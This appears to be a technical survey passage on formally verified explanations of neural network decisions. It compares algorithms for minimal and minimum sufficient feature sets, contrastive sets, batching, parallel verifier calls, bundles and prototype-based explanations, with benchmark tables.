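A perceptron is a single weighted sum with a threshold, so a program can rank the features by how strongly each one supports the decision and keep the top ones. With decision trees, checking a set is quick, but choosing among the sets is still hard. *Provably Explaining Neural Additive Models* describes a similar difference between checking and choosing for monotonic networks, in which raising an input never lowers the output, as in the loan network.

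These are worst-case results, which Barceló and colleagues acknowledge as a limitation. They do not rule out a method that is fast on most of the networks and inputs people care about.

### Explanations as hitting sets

One counterexample can rule out many sets at once. The network refuses the applicant at (1, 0, 0), who differs from (1, 1, 1) only in repayment record and postcode (x2 and x3). Any set that leaves both features free allows this refusal, so every sufficient set must contain x2 or x3.

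A set is sufficient exactly when it shares at least one feature with every contrastive set. If S shares no feature with some contrastive set C, then fixing S leaves every feature in C free, and changing those features can change the decision, so S is not sufficient. Conversely, if S is not sufficient, the features outside S form a contrastive set that shares no feature with S.

A hitting set of a collection of sets shares at least one element with every set in the collection. The minimal explanations are therefore the minimal hitting sets of the contrastive sets, and the minimum explanations are the smallest of these hitting sets. Conversely, the minimal contrastive sets are the minimal hitting sets of the explanations. For the applicant at (1, 1, 1), the minimal contrastive sets are {x1, x3} and {x2, x3}. Their minimal hitting sets are {x3} and {x1, x2}, so these are the two minimal explanations.

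### Finding the minimum with counterexamples

Nobody has the full list of contrastive sets at the start, and it can be exponentially long. Ignatiev and colleagues therefore build it up as they go:

1. Start with an empty list of sets to hit.
2. Find a smallest set h that hits everything on the list.
3. Ask the verifier whether h is sufficient. If the answer is UNSAT, return h.
4. If the answer is SAT, add the features that the counterexample changed to the list as a new set, and go back to step 2.

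On the loan network, a run can go like this:

| Candidate h | Answer | New set to hit |
|---|---|---|
| empty set | SAT: (0, 0, 0) | {x1, x2, x3} |
| {x1} | SAT: (1, 0, 0) | {x2, x3} |
| {x2} | SAT: (0, 1, 0) | {x1, x3} |
| {x3} | UNSAT | |

After the third counterexample, x3 is the only single feature that hits all three sets. Every set on the list is contrastive, so every sufficient set must hit all of them. No set smaller than h does, so the answer is a minimum explanation.

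The run takes four verifier calls, one more than deletion. It would have taken only two if the program had picked {x3} when it broke the tie after the first counterexample. That counterexample, (0, 0, 0), changed every feature, so it ruled out only the empty set. Counterexamples that change few features rule out more candidates.

With many features, the list can become very long. Step 2 is then difficult, because finding a smallest hitting set is NP-hard. The verifier queries are also difficult, because the candidates are small and leave nearly every feature free. In the last query, the verifier has to prove that the decision holds over the whole domain of those free features.

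The two algorithms also give different results if we stop them early. With deletion, the features still fixed are a sufficient set, though it may be larger than necessary. The hitting-set algorithm gives us no explanation, only a lower bound on its size, since no sufficient set can be smaller than the latest h.

### Minimal against minimum on twelve datasets

Ignatiev and colleagues ran both algorithms on 12 public datasets with 9 to 32 features and 164 to 691 rows each. For each dataset they trained a network with one hidden layer of 10, 15 or 20 units and an accuracy of at least 92%. They then tried to explain every row on a laptop, with a limit of 1,800 seconds per dataset. They used either CPLEX, a MILP solver, or Yices2, the fastest of the four SMT solvers they had tried.

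The table gives averages per explanation, with sizes in features and times in seconds. A dash means that the run did not finish.

| Dataset (features) | Minimal: size | MILP | SMT | Minimum: size | MILP | SMT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| australian (14) | 8.79 | 0.33 | 1.38 | – | – | – |
| auto (25) | 19.99 | 0.36 | 2.69 | – | – | – |
| backache (32) | 19.28 | 0.85 | 5.08 | – | – | – |
| breast-cancer (9) | 5.15 | 0.20 | 0.65 | 4.86 | 0.41 | 2.18 |
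| cleve (13) | 8.62 | 0.32 | 3.32 | 7.89 | 5.14 | – |
| cleveland (13) | 9.23 | 0.34 | – | 8.92 | 2.03 | – |
| glass (9) | 7.82 | 0.15 | 0.18 | 7.68 | 0.29 | 1.13 |
| glass2 (9) | 5.20 | 0.15 | 0.47 | 4.51 | 0.74 | 3.31 |
| heart-statlog (13) | 8.13 | 0.15 | 0.13 | 7.09 | 1.01 | 1.51 |
| hepatitis (19) | 11.42 | 0.06 | 0.07 | 9.39 | 2.89 | 4.07 |
| spect (22) | 7.31 | 0.07 | 0.13 | 6.44 | 0.67 | 1.61 |
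| voting (16) | 4.56 | 0.13 | 0.04 | 3.46 | 0.25 | 0.30 |

Minimal explanations contained 60.5% of the features on average, and minimum explanations 52.6%. These averages overstate the difference, because the 52.6% leaves out three datasets on which the search for minimum explanations did not finish. On the nine where it did, minimal explanations averaged 58.2%, so the difference is under six percentage points. On six of those nine, it was less than one feature. The largest difference was about two features out of 19, on hepatitis, where minimum explanations took almost fifty times as long to compute on average (2.89 seconds instead of 0.06).

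The MILP solver was usually faster, and always faster for minimum explanations. For minimal explanations, the SMT solver was slightly faster on heart-statlog and voting, but its times were less predictable. It took 61 seconds to find one minimal explanation on cleve, while the MILP solver never took more than 2.75 seconds to find one on any dataset.

The dashes look worse than they are because the time limit applied to a whole dataset. With 691 rows, an average of 2.6 seconds per row would have been enough to fail. A bank that needs to explain one refusal could wait much longer than that.

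For images, Ignatiev and colleagues trained networks with 15 or 20 hidden units to tell two digits apart, such as 1 and 3. With the MILP solver, a minimal explanation took about 53 seconds on average and contained 64% of the 784 pixels. Within an hour, the SMT solvers did not produce any explanations, and neither type of solver found a minimum one. They concluded that the overall advantage of minimum explanations "seems questionable".

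The choice of model can affect an explanation's length more than the choice between minimal and minimum. Shih and colleagues needed at least nine votes to explain their classifier's prediction for one Republican congressman. Ignatiev and colleagues trained four neural networks on the same voting data and found minimal explanations of only three to five votes for the same congressman. They suggest the networks may generalise better. The networks may also just rely on fewer votes, which would make explanations short whether or not relying on those votes is sensible.

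### Proving that an explanation is nearly the smallest

When the minimum explanation is too hard to compute, it can still be possible to prove that a given explanation is not much larger than the minimum. *Towards Formal XAI* does this using the smallest contrastive sets.

If changing one feature alone can alter the decision, that feature must be in every explanation. The program finds all such features with one query each. It then looks for pairs of the remaining features that can alter the decision together, and every explanation must contain at least one feature from each pair. We can draw these pairs as a graph, with a dot for each feature and a line for each pair. The smallest set of dots that touches every line is called a minimum vertex cover, and it gives

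lower bound = number of single features + size of the minimum vertex cover

In the loan network, no single feature can alter the decision alone, and the pairs that can are {x1, x3} and {x2, x3}. Both pairs contain x3, so the lower bound on the explanation's size is 1, which proves that {x3} is a minimum explanation. If deletion had returned {x1, x2}, the bound would tell us that it was at most twice as large as necessary.

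Each of these queries takes little computation because all but one or two features are fixed, but an image has a great many pairs. The program searches for pairs alongside the deletion algorithm, which provides the upper bound. It can also use the contrastive sets it finds to skip some of the deletion algorithm's queries.

The experiments used digits from MNIST and items of clothing from Fashion-MNIST, two datasets with the same image size and number of classes. Both networks had hidden layers of 30 and 10 units, and they were 96.6% accurate on digits and 87.6% accurate on clothing. The experiments covered the 100 images in each dataset on which the network was least confident, and Marabou could run for an hour per image on a single processor core. The free pixels could take any value. The average ratio between the size of the explanation found and the lower bound was 1.61 on MNIST and 1.19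 on Fashion-MNIST (1.23 in the appendix), so the explanations were on average at most 61% larger than the minimum on MNIST and at most about 20% larger on Fashion-MNIST.

Only 16% of the MNIST runs finished within the hour, while all of the Fashion-MNIST runs did. Most of the MNIST explanations were therefore sufficient sets that still contained untested pixels, and more time would probably have lowered the ratio.

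The lower bound used in the ratio may be too high. The program found a vertex cover with a fast greedy algorithm, whose result can be twice as large as the smallest cover. On the loan network's graph, the algorithm might pick the line between x1 and x3 and take both ends, which gives a cover of size 2. But 2 is not a valid lower bound, because {x3} alone is sufficient. Halving the greedy result gives a valid bound. The published ratios are proven only if the program did this. Otherwise, the explanations could be further from the minimum than reported.

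The lower bound also depends on the choice of images. When the network is barely confident, many single pixels can probably change its decision, and each one raises the bound. When it is more confident, there may be no contrastive sets of one or two features. For the applicant at (1, 1, 1) with ε = 0.5, the network refuses the loan only if all three features fall to 0.5. The lower bound from singles and pairs is then 0, although the minimum explanation has one feature. Adding sets of three would fix this example, but an MNIST image has far too many to check.

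### Networks that make the minimum affordable

Another way out is to choose a network whose structure makes the search easy. A neural additive model gives each feature its own small network and adds up the results:

f(x) = β₀ + f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂) + … + fₙ(xₙ)

For an approval, freeing feature i can lower the score by at most

Δᵢ = fᵢ(vᵢ) − (lowest value of fᵢ over the allowed xᵢ)

The drops add up, as in a weighted sum, so a set is sufficient if the free features' drops total less than the score.

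Suppose an approval has a score of 1.5 and four features with drops of 0.4, 0.5, 0.9 and 1.2. Starting with the smallest drops, we can free two features for a total of 0.9, but freeing a third would raise the total to 1.8, more than the score. So the minimum explanation consists of the other two features. An algorithm that frees the feature with the drop of 1.2 first cannot free any other, and ends with a minimal explanation of three features.

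Computing a drop exactly is difficult because it means finding the lowest output of a neural network. *Provably Explaining Neural Additive Models* computes each drop only precisely enough to rank the features. For each feature, a verifier gives an upper and a lower bound on the lowest value of fᵢ, and the program keeps halving the interval between them until the intervals for different features no longer overlap. This can run in parallel, and each query concerns a small network with a single input. The program then frees features in order, starting with the smallest drop, and uses binary search to find how many it can free. With 1,000 features, the search takes about ten queries to the full model, whereas deletion takes 1,000.

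The paper compares this method with deletion in two orders, the order in which the dataset lists the features and an order by sensitivity. The averages, in features and seconds, were:

| Dataset | Minimum | Deletion, listed order | Deletion, sensitivity order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breast Cancer | 4.00 (36 s) | 16.58 (635 s) | 16.27 (637 s) |
| CREDIT | 3.76 (133 s) | 12.42 (474 s) | 3.82 (408 s) |
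| FICO HELOC | 5.59 (318 s) | 15.60 (146 s) | 9.45 (250 s) |

The minimum explanation was the quickest to compute on the first two datasets but the slowest on FICO HELOC, a dataset of credit applications. On CREDIT, the sensitivity order produced explanations within a tenth of a feature of the minimum size, so the new method mainly saved time there.

People often interpret additive models by plotting each fᵢ at sampled points. With 1,000 evenly spaced samples in place of each verifier query, an explanation took only 5 to 7 seconds and was even smaller, averaging 2.67 features on CREDIT and 3.04 on FICO HELOC. But no sufficient set can be smaller than the minimum, so some of these explanations had to be wrong. A verifier confirmed only 31% of them on CREDIT and 25% on FICO HELOC.

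### When features interact

Additive models cannot represent a rule such as "a good income counts only with a good repayment record". *Do Feature Interactions Break Explainability?* (2026) allows terms that depend on several features at once. Its main negative theorem is that finding a minimum explanation is then Σ₂ᵖ-hard again, even if each term involves at most a fixed number of features. The printed proof has a gap, because it assumes a logical formula in which one short condition mentions every feature, which limits the formula to a fixed number of features. The theorem is still plausible, because terms with three features each already make checking a single set of features co-NP-complete.

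The positive result is more useful in practice. The method puts features that share a term into the same group, and merges groups that overlap. If every group ends up small, the minimum becomes affordable again. The loan network has this structure, since h1 depends only on income and repayment record and h2 only on postcode. The groups are {x1, x2} and {x3}, and the largest drops in the score of 1.5 are:

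| Freed within the group | Largest drop |
|---|---|
| x1 | 1 |
| x2 | 1 |
| x1 and x2 | 1 |
| x3 | 1 |

The total drop has to stay below 1.5, so we can free features in only one group. Freeing both features of the larger group leaves {x3}, the minimum explanation.

In a larger model, a verifier computes upper and lower bounds on each drop. A MILP solver then finds the smallest set of features to fix, once with the pessimistic bounds and once with the optimistic ones. If the two sets have the same size, the pessimistic one is a minimum explanation. Otherwise, the program tightens the bounds and tries again. A group of s features has 2ˢ − 1 drops to bound, so the groups must be small.

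On nine tabular datasets with terms of up to two features and ε = 0.1, this method gave smaller explanations on average than deletion in either order, and on seven of the nine it was also faster than both. The difference in size varied a lot. On German Credit, explanations contained 31% of the features, compared with 55% for deletion in sensitivity order. On California Housing, the figures were 15.7% and 15.8%, and the new method took five times as long. On HELOC, they were 21% and 55% for the better deletion order, but deletion took close to an hour per input on average, and some runs probably ran out of time with features still untested, which would exaggerate the difference.

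If many features interact, the groups merge into one large group and the method no longer helps. The paper then uses a stricter kind of sufficiency, in which a free feature may take different values in different terms. A set that passes this test is also sufficient in the ordinary sense, but the smallest such set may not be a minimum explanation. In the experiments, these sets were smaller than those from both versions of deletion on only four of the nine datasets.

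The interactions improved accuracy slightly. On COMPAS, a dataset about reoffending, accuracy rose from 66.5% without interactions to 68.0% with small groups, while the average time per explanation rose from 4 to 40 seconds. On Heart Disease, accuracy did not change and the time rose from 1 to 183 seconds. These figures can help a lender choose a new model, but they don't help an auditor who has to explain an unrestricted network that is already in use.

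### When the smaller set is worth the cost

For a small network with up to about 20 features, a minimum explanation often takes only seconds to compute, so it is worth trying for one. The reduction in size will often be less than one feature, but the lender also has less control over the result, which is a better reason to compute it. For the applicant at (1, 1, 1), a minimum explanation has to be {x3}, whatever order the lender prefers.

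This protection is only partial. Several minimum explanations can tie, as {x1}, {x2} and {x3} do at ε = 0.6, so someone still has to choose. The smallest set can also leave out a suspect feature. If income and postcode swapped places in the loan network, the minimum explanation would be income alone, and readers would not learn that postcode and repayment record together also guarantee approval. An auditor with few features would do better to compute all the minimal contrastive sets. Their minimal hitting sets are all the minimal explanations, so the auditor will see any suspect feature that appears in one of those explanations.

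For images and unrestricted networks, the first step is to look for a better traversal order, which can halve the size of an explanation, as it did for traffic signs. A lower bound can then show whether more searching is worthwhile. If an explanation has 100 pixels and the bound is 90, further work can remove at most ten. If the bound is 5, the explanation may be far larger than necessary or the bound may be weak, and trying a few more orders is the quickest way to find out.

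## Reducing the number and difficulty of verifier calls

For an image, even a minimal explanation takes a long time to compute. The deletion algorithm calls the verifier once per feature, so an MNIST image with 784 pixels takes 784 calls. These run one after another because each query depends on the previous answers. On a small digit network, Izza and colleagues measured an average of 0.28 seconds per call, or 220 seconds per image. On a convolutional digit network, all 25 runs exceeded their limit of four hours per image, which allowed an average of about 18 seconds per call.

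### Freeing features in batches

A single call can test many features at once. If the decision holds with all of them free, the program can free the whole batch. To find such batches, Wu and colleagues use a form of binary search in VeriX+:

1. Split the untested features in half, keeping them in traversal order.
2. Test whether the first half can be free together with everything already free.
3. If it can, free it and test the second half. If that half fails, return to step 1 with the second half only.
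4. If the first half fails, apply the whole procedure to the first half and then to the second.

A feature that fails a test on its own stays fixed.

Suppose there are 64 features, and a batch fails exactly when it contains at least one of the last two. The first 32 pass and the other 32 fail. Repeatedly halving the failing batch gives the same result at sizes 16, 8, 4 and 2, which brings the count to ten calls. Two more calls show that each of the last two features has to stay, for a total of 12 calls instead of 64.

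If all 64 features are needed, binary search makes 95 calls because it tests every feature alone and also tests 31 larger batches, which fail without identifying which features are needed. For an MNIST image, the worst case is 1,295 calls instead of 784.

The number of calls depends on where the needed features are as well as how many there are. If the last 32 of the 64 are needed, binary search makes 49 calls. If needed and unneeded features alternate, it makes 95, because every batch contains a needed one. So binary search is worth using when most features can be freed and the traversal order puts them next to each other. With a perfect order, it makes fewer calls than deletion as long as less than about two-thirds of the features are needed.

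If no call times out, binary search returns the same explanation as deletion with the same feature order. If a batch passes, deletion would have freed each of its features in turn, since freeing fewer features adds no counterexamples. If a batch fails, the program keeps splitting it until it reaches the same single-feature tests. For the loan applicant at (1, 1, 1), the order x1, x2, x3 takes two calls. The first frees income and repayment record together, and the second shows that postcode has to stay. The order x3, x1, x2 takes four calls, one more than deletion, to reach {x1, x2}.

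### When to stop testing batches

Some other tools start a new binary search after each needed feature they find. With 1,024 pixels, a search takes up to ten calls, so an explanation of more than about 100 pixels can take more calls than testing every pixel once. Izza and colleagues tried this on images and always needed more calls than there were pixels. VeriX+ avoids most of the calls added by restarting because it continues from the batches it has already split.

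FaVeX, the tool by De Palma and colleagues, starts with all the features in one batch and halves any batch that fails. The first time a single feature fails, it switches to testing the remaining features one by one. The team found that further large batches are unlikely to pass after that, which makes sense if the order puts the needed features last.

If FaVeX works through the batches from the front of the order, its worst case for 64 features is 70 calls instead of 95. But it depends more heavily on a good order. If only the first feature is needed, FaVeX still makes 70 calls, while the search in VeriX+ makes 17.

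A large batch is also hard to verify, because many features are free at once. FaVeX therefore gives batch queries a tenth of the time limit it gives single-feature queries. This is safe because FaVeX splits any batch that times out.

### QuickXplain

QuickXplain is a 2004 algorithm for finding conflicts among constraints. Huang and Marques-Silva adapted it to explanations, and VeriX+ includes a version that makes fewer verifier calls than theirs. When the first half of a batch of features cannot be freed, binary search immediately searches that half for the needed features, whereas QuickXplain first tests the second half and frees it if it can. QuickXplain then searches the first half, or both halves if neither can be freed.

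If only the last two of 64 features are needed, QuickXplain makes 7 verifier calls, because it doesn't test the second half as a whole after freeing the first. If all 64 are needed, it makes 126.

Because QuickXplain can free later features before earlier ones, it can also return a different explanation. Take the loan network with the order x3, x1, x2, for which deletion returns {x1, x2}:

| Features tested together | Already free | Answer | Outcome |
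|---|---|---|---|
| x3, x1 | none | SAT: (0, 1, 0) | try the other half |
| x2 | none | UNSAT | free x2 |
| x3 | x2 | SAT: (1, 0, 0) | try the other half |
| x1 | x2 | UNSAT | free x1 |
| x3 | x1, x2 | SAT: (0, 0, 0) | keep x3 |

The result is {x3}, even though postcode came first in the order. QuickXplain returns {x3} for all six orders of the three features, so a lender could no longer hide postcode just by testing it first. But this protection is fragile because it depends on giving the first half the extra feature when the number of features is odd. If the second half gets it and postcode comes first, the program tests postcode alone, frees it and returns {x1, x2}.

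### Ordering features by bounds

All these methods work better if the features that can be freed come early in the order. To choose the order, VeriX+ varies one pixel at a time within ε and computes a lower bound on the score of the original class. Pixels with the highest bounds come first, because varying them affects the prediction least.

Interval propagation can compute the bound by pushing a range of values through the network layer by layer. For a loan applicant at (1, 1, 0.9), let income range from 0 to 1. Then x1 + x2 − 1 lies between 0 and 1, and so does h1. Since h2 is 0.9, s is at least 0.4. CROWN, another method, replaces each ReLU with straight-line bounds, which lets it account for how different units depend on the same input. Both methods take much less computation than a verifier call, and the program can compute the bounds for all pixels in parallel.

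A loose bound can make the explanation larger but not wrong, because it affects only the order in which features are checked. Wu and colleagues chose their software for fully connected networks partly because its tighter bounds gave smaller explanations.

The ranking is still based on freeing one feature at a time. For the applicant at (1, 1, 0.9), freeing the repayment record also gives a lower bound of 0.4, and freeing postcode gives 0.5. Postcode therefore comes first, and deletion or binary search returns {x1, x2} instead of {x3}, as with VeriX's older ranking.

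De Palma and colleagues rank features by a lower bound on the margin between the original class and the highest-scoring other class, because the decision depends on this margin. If varying a pixel lowers the scores of all the classes equally, the original class's score falls, but the margin and the decision stay the same.

### How much each change helps

Wu and colleagues used the Marabou verifier to test these changes on six image networks, each with only 20 ReLU units. The images came from MNIST, the GTSRB traffic signs, and CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs in ten classes. For each network, they used the first 100 test images, left out those with empty explanations, and set ε to 5% for MNIST and 1% for the other two datasets.

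The table gives the average explanation size in pixels, followed by the average time in seconds in brackets. "FC" means fully connected and "CNN" means convolutional. Every column after the first includes rival ranking, which tests the highest-scoring rival classes first so that a failing test ends sooner.

| Network | VeriX | Rival ranking | Binary search | QuickXplain | Binary search, bound order | QuickXplain, bound order |
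|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST-FC | 186.7 (92) | 186.7 (81) | 186.7 (30) | 186.3 (32) | 179.5 (28) | 179.0 (32) |
| MNIST-CNN | 105.7 (439) | 105.7 (399) | 105.7 (46) | 105.7 (52) | 100.8 (42) | 100.6 (47) |
| GTSRB-FC | 529.4 (615) | 529.4 (488) | 529.4 (234) | 485.0 (287) | 333.6 (150) | 333.4 (196) |
| GTSRB-CNN | 569.0 (1,898) | 569.0 (1,313) | 569.0 (394) | 506.0 (466) | 355.8 (251) | 355.3 (330) |
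| CIFAR10-FC | 588.9 (438) | 588.9 (358) | 588.9 (292) | 582.4 (384) | 465.8 (239) | 465.7 (317) |
| CIFAR10-CNN | 664.8 (1,617) | 664.8 (1,034) | 664.8 (448) | 652.9 (568) | 553.5 (371) | 552.8 (482) |

Binary search cut the average time by the largest proportion on MNIST-CNN, where explanations contain only 13% of the pixels. The time fell from VeriX's 399 seconds to 46, and the new order reduced it further to 42. On CIFAR10-FC, where explanations contain more than half of the pixels, binary search cut it by only 18%.

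On CIFAR10-CNN, binary search more than halved the time even though 65% of the pixels stayed in the explanation, which is close to the share at which it should no longer reduce the number of calls. This is probably because calls take different amounts of time. A test that passes takes nine queries, one per rival class, while one that fails can stop at the first counterexample. Binary search mainly replaces passing tests, because it can test a batch of 50 pixels with the same nine queries as a single pixel, though each query is harder.

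The bound-based order made explanations 37% smaller on both traffic-sign networks. For one photograph of a 30 mph sign, the explanation shrank from 276 pixels, many scattered over the background, to 117, mostly around the number. On MNIST, the reduction was only 4% to 5%. Wu and colleagues suspect that the MNIST explanations were already close to the smallest possible, but they didn't compute lower bounds to check.

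Testing pixels in a better order doesn't always save time by itself. When Wu and colleagues tested pixels one by one, the new order increased explanation time from 1,313 to 1,431 seconds for GTSRB-CNN and from 1,034 to 1,153 seconds for CIFAR10-CNN. More pixels passed their tests, and each pass required nine proofs. With binary search, the same order reduced explanation time for both networks.

Only with the old order does QuickXplain offer the trade between size and time that Wu and colleagues describe: it made explanations on traffic signs about 10% smaller. With the new, bound-based order, it saved less than one pixel on average and took 13% to 33% longer, so binary search with that order is the better default.

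### Learning from earlier counterexamples

A counterexample found for one feature can make later verifier calls unnecessary or easier. *Towards Formal XAI* uses such counterexamples in two ways and also uses binary search.

The program collects contrastive sets of one or two features for its lower bound, and deletion can also use them to skip verifier calls. Deletion can keep any feature that is contrastive alone, and once it has freed one feature of a contrastive pair, it can keep the other. For the applicant at (1, 1, 1), the pairs are {x1, x3} and {x2, x3}, so once the program frees postcode (x3), it can keep income and repayment record without testing them.

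The other idea is to reuse earlier counterexamples. When the program tests a new feature, it can first fix the freed features at their values in an earlier counterexample and let only the new feature vary. Inputs that change the decision may well lie close together, so this smaller search could find another one. Normally, every freed feature may take any value in the domain, and the search grows as more features are freed.

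In the same order, x3, x1, x2, the program frees postcode, then tests income and gets the counterexample (0, 1, 0). To test the repayment record, it fixes postcode at 0 and keeps income at 1. Only the repayment record can still vary, so the verifier quickly finds the counterexample (1, 0, 0).

A counterexample found this way is genuine, so the feature has to stay. An UNSAT answer does not rule out counterexamples elsewhere in the domain, so the program has to run the full query before it can free the feature. For example, if the program had pinned postcode to 1, no value of the repayment record would have led to a refusal, even though the repayment record is needed. The program can also let the freed features vary slightly around their values in the old counterexample, which makes finding a new one more likely but enlarges the search.

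The experiments used 100 MNIST images to compare plain deletion with a version that combined all three devices. Both ordered features by LIME scores. Within an hour, the improved version settled 40.4% more features on average, and its explanations were 9.7% smaller. Most runs did not finish, so their explanations still include untested pixels.

The researchers also switched off each technique in turn. Pinning increased the number of settled features the most, while binary search shrank the explanations the most. This is expected, because pinning can only show that a feature stays in the explanation, and binary search frees many features at once.

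### Running calls in parallel

With more processors, a program can test several features at the same time, but it can't simply free every feature that passes. For the applicant at (1, 1, 1), the verifier returns UNSAT if only income or only postcode is free. But if both are free, the network refuses the applicant at (0, 1, 0). Each test kept the other feature fixed, so its result no longer applies once that feature is freed.

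A counterexample, however, remains valid. If the decision can change when feature i is free and the other remaining features are fixed, it can still change after the program frees more of them. The program can therefore test features in parallel and keep every one that fails. *FAME* can free several features at once because it relies on a certificate for the whole batch instead of separate tests.

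SwiftXplain, a tool by Izza and colleagues, uses parallel calls in two ways. The first, used while at least three-quarters of the features are untested, searches for one needed feature at a time. It puts the untested features in order and tries many cut-off points at once, fixing the features before each cut-off and freeing those after it. The features after the earliest cut-off without a counterexample can be dropped from the explanation, and the next round searches the chunk just before that cut-off. With 59 calls at a time, finding a needed pixel among 784 takes about two rounds, compared with about ten for an ordinary binary search.

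Later, when fewer features remain, SwiftXplain tests a group of them individually in parallel. If all of them fail, it keeps the whole group. If any pass, it frees one of those at random. As published, the procedure then discards the counterexamples it found for the features that failed. This seems wasteful, because those features must be kept whatever the program frees next.

In the experiments, deletion ran on 2 processor cores and SwiftXplain on 60. The verifier was MN-BaB, and the networks had up to about 10,000 neurons for MNIST and 95,000 for traffic signs. Each row shows averages over 25 images. A round is one set of parallel verifier calls.

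| Network | Deletion: calls | Deletion: seconds | SwiftXplain: rounds | SwiftXplain: seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GTSRB, dense | 1,024 | 63 | 54 | 12 |
| GTSRB, small convolutional | 1,024 | 65 | 74 | 16 |
| GTSRB, convolutional | – | over 4 hours | 45 | 4,449 |
| MNIST, small dense | 784 | 220 | 111 | 85 |
| MNIST, dense | 784 | 151 | 183 | 137 |
| MNIST, convolutional | – | over 4 hours | 52 | 5,133 |

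Both methods produced explanations of about the same size. The speedup ranged from about 10% on the dense MNIST network to fivefold on the dense traffic-sign network. These networks also had the lowest and highest success rates, respectively, for testing features in groups. On the dense MNIST network, only 11.5% of these tests succeeded for the whole group, and each of the others freed just one pixel. On the dense traffic-sign network, 77.4% succeeded.

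This is a modest gain for 30 times as many cores. With 60 cores, deletion could run on 30 images at once. On the dense MNIST network, that would take about three minutes, whereas SwiftXplain would need more than an hour to explain the images one by one. Parallel search makes more sense when a single explanation is urgent, or when deletion can't finish, as with the two larger convolutional networks. SwiftXplain explained every image on those networks, averaging 74 minutes per image on one and 86 on the other.

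These tests also don't show how much parallel search would speed up VeriX+. VeriX+ made computing explanations for MNIST-CNN about ten times faster without dividing the search among processors, but the times aren't comparable because the networks and verifiers were different. Wu and colleagues name parallel search as possible future work.

### Parallel search for contrastive sets

The same approach works for contrastive sets, with the roles of fixed and free features reversed. *Efficient Contrastive Explanations on Demand* (Izza and Marques-Silva, 2024) presents SwiftCXp, which looks for a minimal set of features whose change can alter the decision. It starts with one counterexample and immediately fixes every pixel that the counterexample left unchanged. On the MNIST networks, this left 49% to 72% of the pixels to examine. On the traffic-sign networks, it hardly helped because the counterexamples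 changed 99% of the pixels.

The paper lists 60 cores in its set-up description and 30 in its results. SwiftCXp found a contrastive set for every image. Its average times were 18 and 68 seconds on two traffic-sign networks, where ordinary binary search never finished within four hours. On a convolutional MNIST network, it took 933 seconds, and binary search again never finished.

On the small dense MNIST network, SwiftCXp averaged 91 seconds and binary search averaged 75, but the binary search average excludes the 35% of images on which it failed to finish.

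A minimal contrastive set can still be too large for a person to learn much from. On the convolutional MNIST network, the sets averaged 572 of the 784 pixels. The initial counterexamples had changed about as many, so the search mostly confirmed that those pixels were needed.

Izza and Marques-Silva also computed 100 contrastive sets per image and counted how often each pixel appeared. This took an average of 253 seconds on the small convolutional traffic-sign network and almost two hours on the dense MNIST network. An auditor could search these sets for a suspect feature. If the feature appears in any of them, it belongs to at least one minimal explanation. If it appears in none of the 100, it may still appear in a set that the program hasn't computed.

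## Explaining in groups of features or in regions

Even when it is found quickly, an explanation of a digit's classification can be hard to read, because it may list a hundred or more pixels, each fixed at its exact shade. Some researchers therefore change the form of the explanation, either by treating a group of features as one unit or by replacing exact values with ranges and more general conditions.

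### Bundles

*Towards Formal XAI* divides the features into non-overlapping groups called bundles. In an image, a bundle might be a patch of neighbouring pixels. The deletion algorithm then frees or keeps each bundle as a whole, whereas binary search splits a failing batch until it reaches single features.

The features in the remaining bundles form an ordinary sufficient set, because the query fixes those features and lets all the others vary independently. The guarantee of minimality is weaker, because the program has shown only that it cannot free any of these bundles as a whole. A bundle may still contain features that the decision doesn't need.

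Suppose the lender groups repayment record and postcode score into a bundle called "background" and leaves income on its own. For the applicant at (1, 1, 1), the background bundle is sufficient and income alone is not, so {x2, x3} is the only minimal bundle explanation, even though the postcode score alone would have been sufficient.

The experiment in *Towards Formal XAI* used the same small networks and low-confidence images as the paper's search for nearly minimum explanations. The quickshift algorithm grouped nearby pixels of similar shade into bundles, and LIME ranked the bundles.

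| | MNIST: bundles | MNIST: pixels | Fashion-MNIST: bundles | Fashion-MNIST: pixels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finished within an hour | 100% | 16% | 100% | 100% |
| Mean time (seconds) | 115.3 | 3,264.5 | 119.6 | 140.8 |
| Ratio to minimum bundle explanation | 1.49 | – | 1.15 | – |
| Ratio to minimum explanation in pixels | 5.13 | 1.61 | 1.62 | 1.23 |

Both ratios again use a lower bound in place of the true minimum. For the first ratio, an explanation must be made of whole bundles, so if changing one bundle can alter the decision, all its pixels count towards the lower bound. For the second, an explanation can be any set of pixels. The same bundle then adds only 1, because fixing one of its pixels might have been enough.

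The ratio of 5.13 on MNIST could therefore come from unnecessary pixels in the bundles, a weak lower bound, or both. If a bundle has 30 pixels and the decision needs 20 of them, the explanation is 1.5 times as large as necessary, but the bound allows for a factor of 30. The experiment doesn't show how much each cause contributes.

A user who wants a minimal explanation made of single features can run deletion again on the features in the bundle explanation. For the "background" bundle, two more queries reduce {x2, x3} to {x3}. On an image, this second pass takes up some of the time that bundling saved.

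### The choice of groups

Quickshift uses only the image, so its segments follow visible edges even if the network's decision doesn't depend on those edges. If the decision depends on a single background pixel, the explanation must include that pixel's whole segment. Larger segments require fewer verifier calls but add more unnecessary pixels to the explanation.

The grouping can also hide which feature mattered. The "background" explanation is proved correct, but it doesn't show that the postcode alone determined the decision. Some groups are easier to justify, such as the one-hot inputs that encode a single categorical variable.

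*Towards Formal XAI* describes bundle explanations as less complex and more comprehensible. The researchers based this on their own inspection of sample images and report no test with other people. They chose images that the network classified with high confidence, because those have smaller explanations. A few solid patches are probably easier to look at than scattered pixels, but that doesn't establish that they help people understand the network better.

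### Prototypes as units

Explanations can also use units that the network learned in training. In ProtoPNet, these are prototypes, pieces of training images that are typical of a class. The network measures how strongly each prototype appears anywhere in the image, called its activation, and computes the class scores as weighted sums of the activations. Its explanation consists of the prototypes with the highest activations, up to a number chosen in advance.

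*Formal Abductive Latent Explanations for Prototype-Based Networks* (Soria, Chihani and colleagues, 2025) shows how this can mislead. In its example, a network classifies a bird as a royal penguin by 115 points to 47 for emperor penguin. The strongest activation is 8, for a royal penguin's beak. But another image with the same activation for the beak also has strong emperor features, and the network classifies it as an emperor penguin by 137 to 115.

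Their simplest remedy adds prototypes to the explanation, highest activation first, until the decision is guaranteed. Each unlisted prototype may have any activation between 0 and the lowest listed activation. Because the scores are weighted sums, a program can calculate the worst case without a solver. Two prototypes are enough for the penguin: the royal beak at 8 and an emperor's yellow neck patch at 3. No other activation can then exceed 3, and in the worst case royal penguin still wins by 95 to 81. The neck patch is evidence for the wrong species, but it belongs in the explanation because its activation limits all the unlisted ones.

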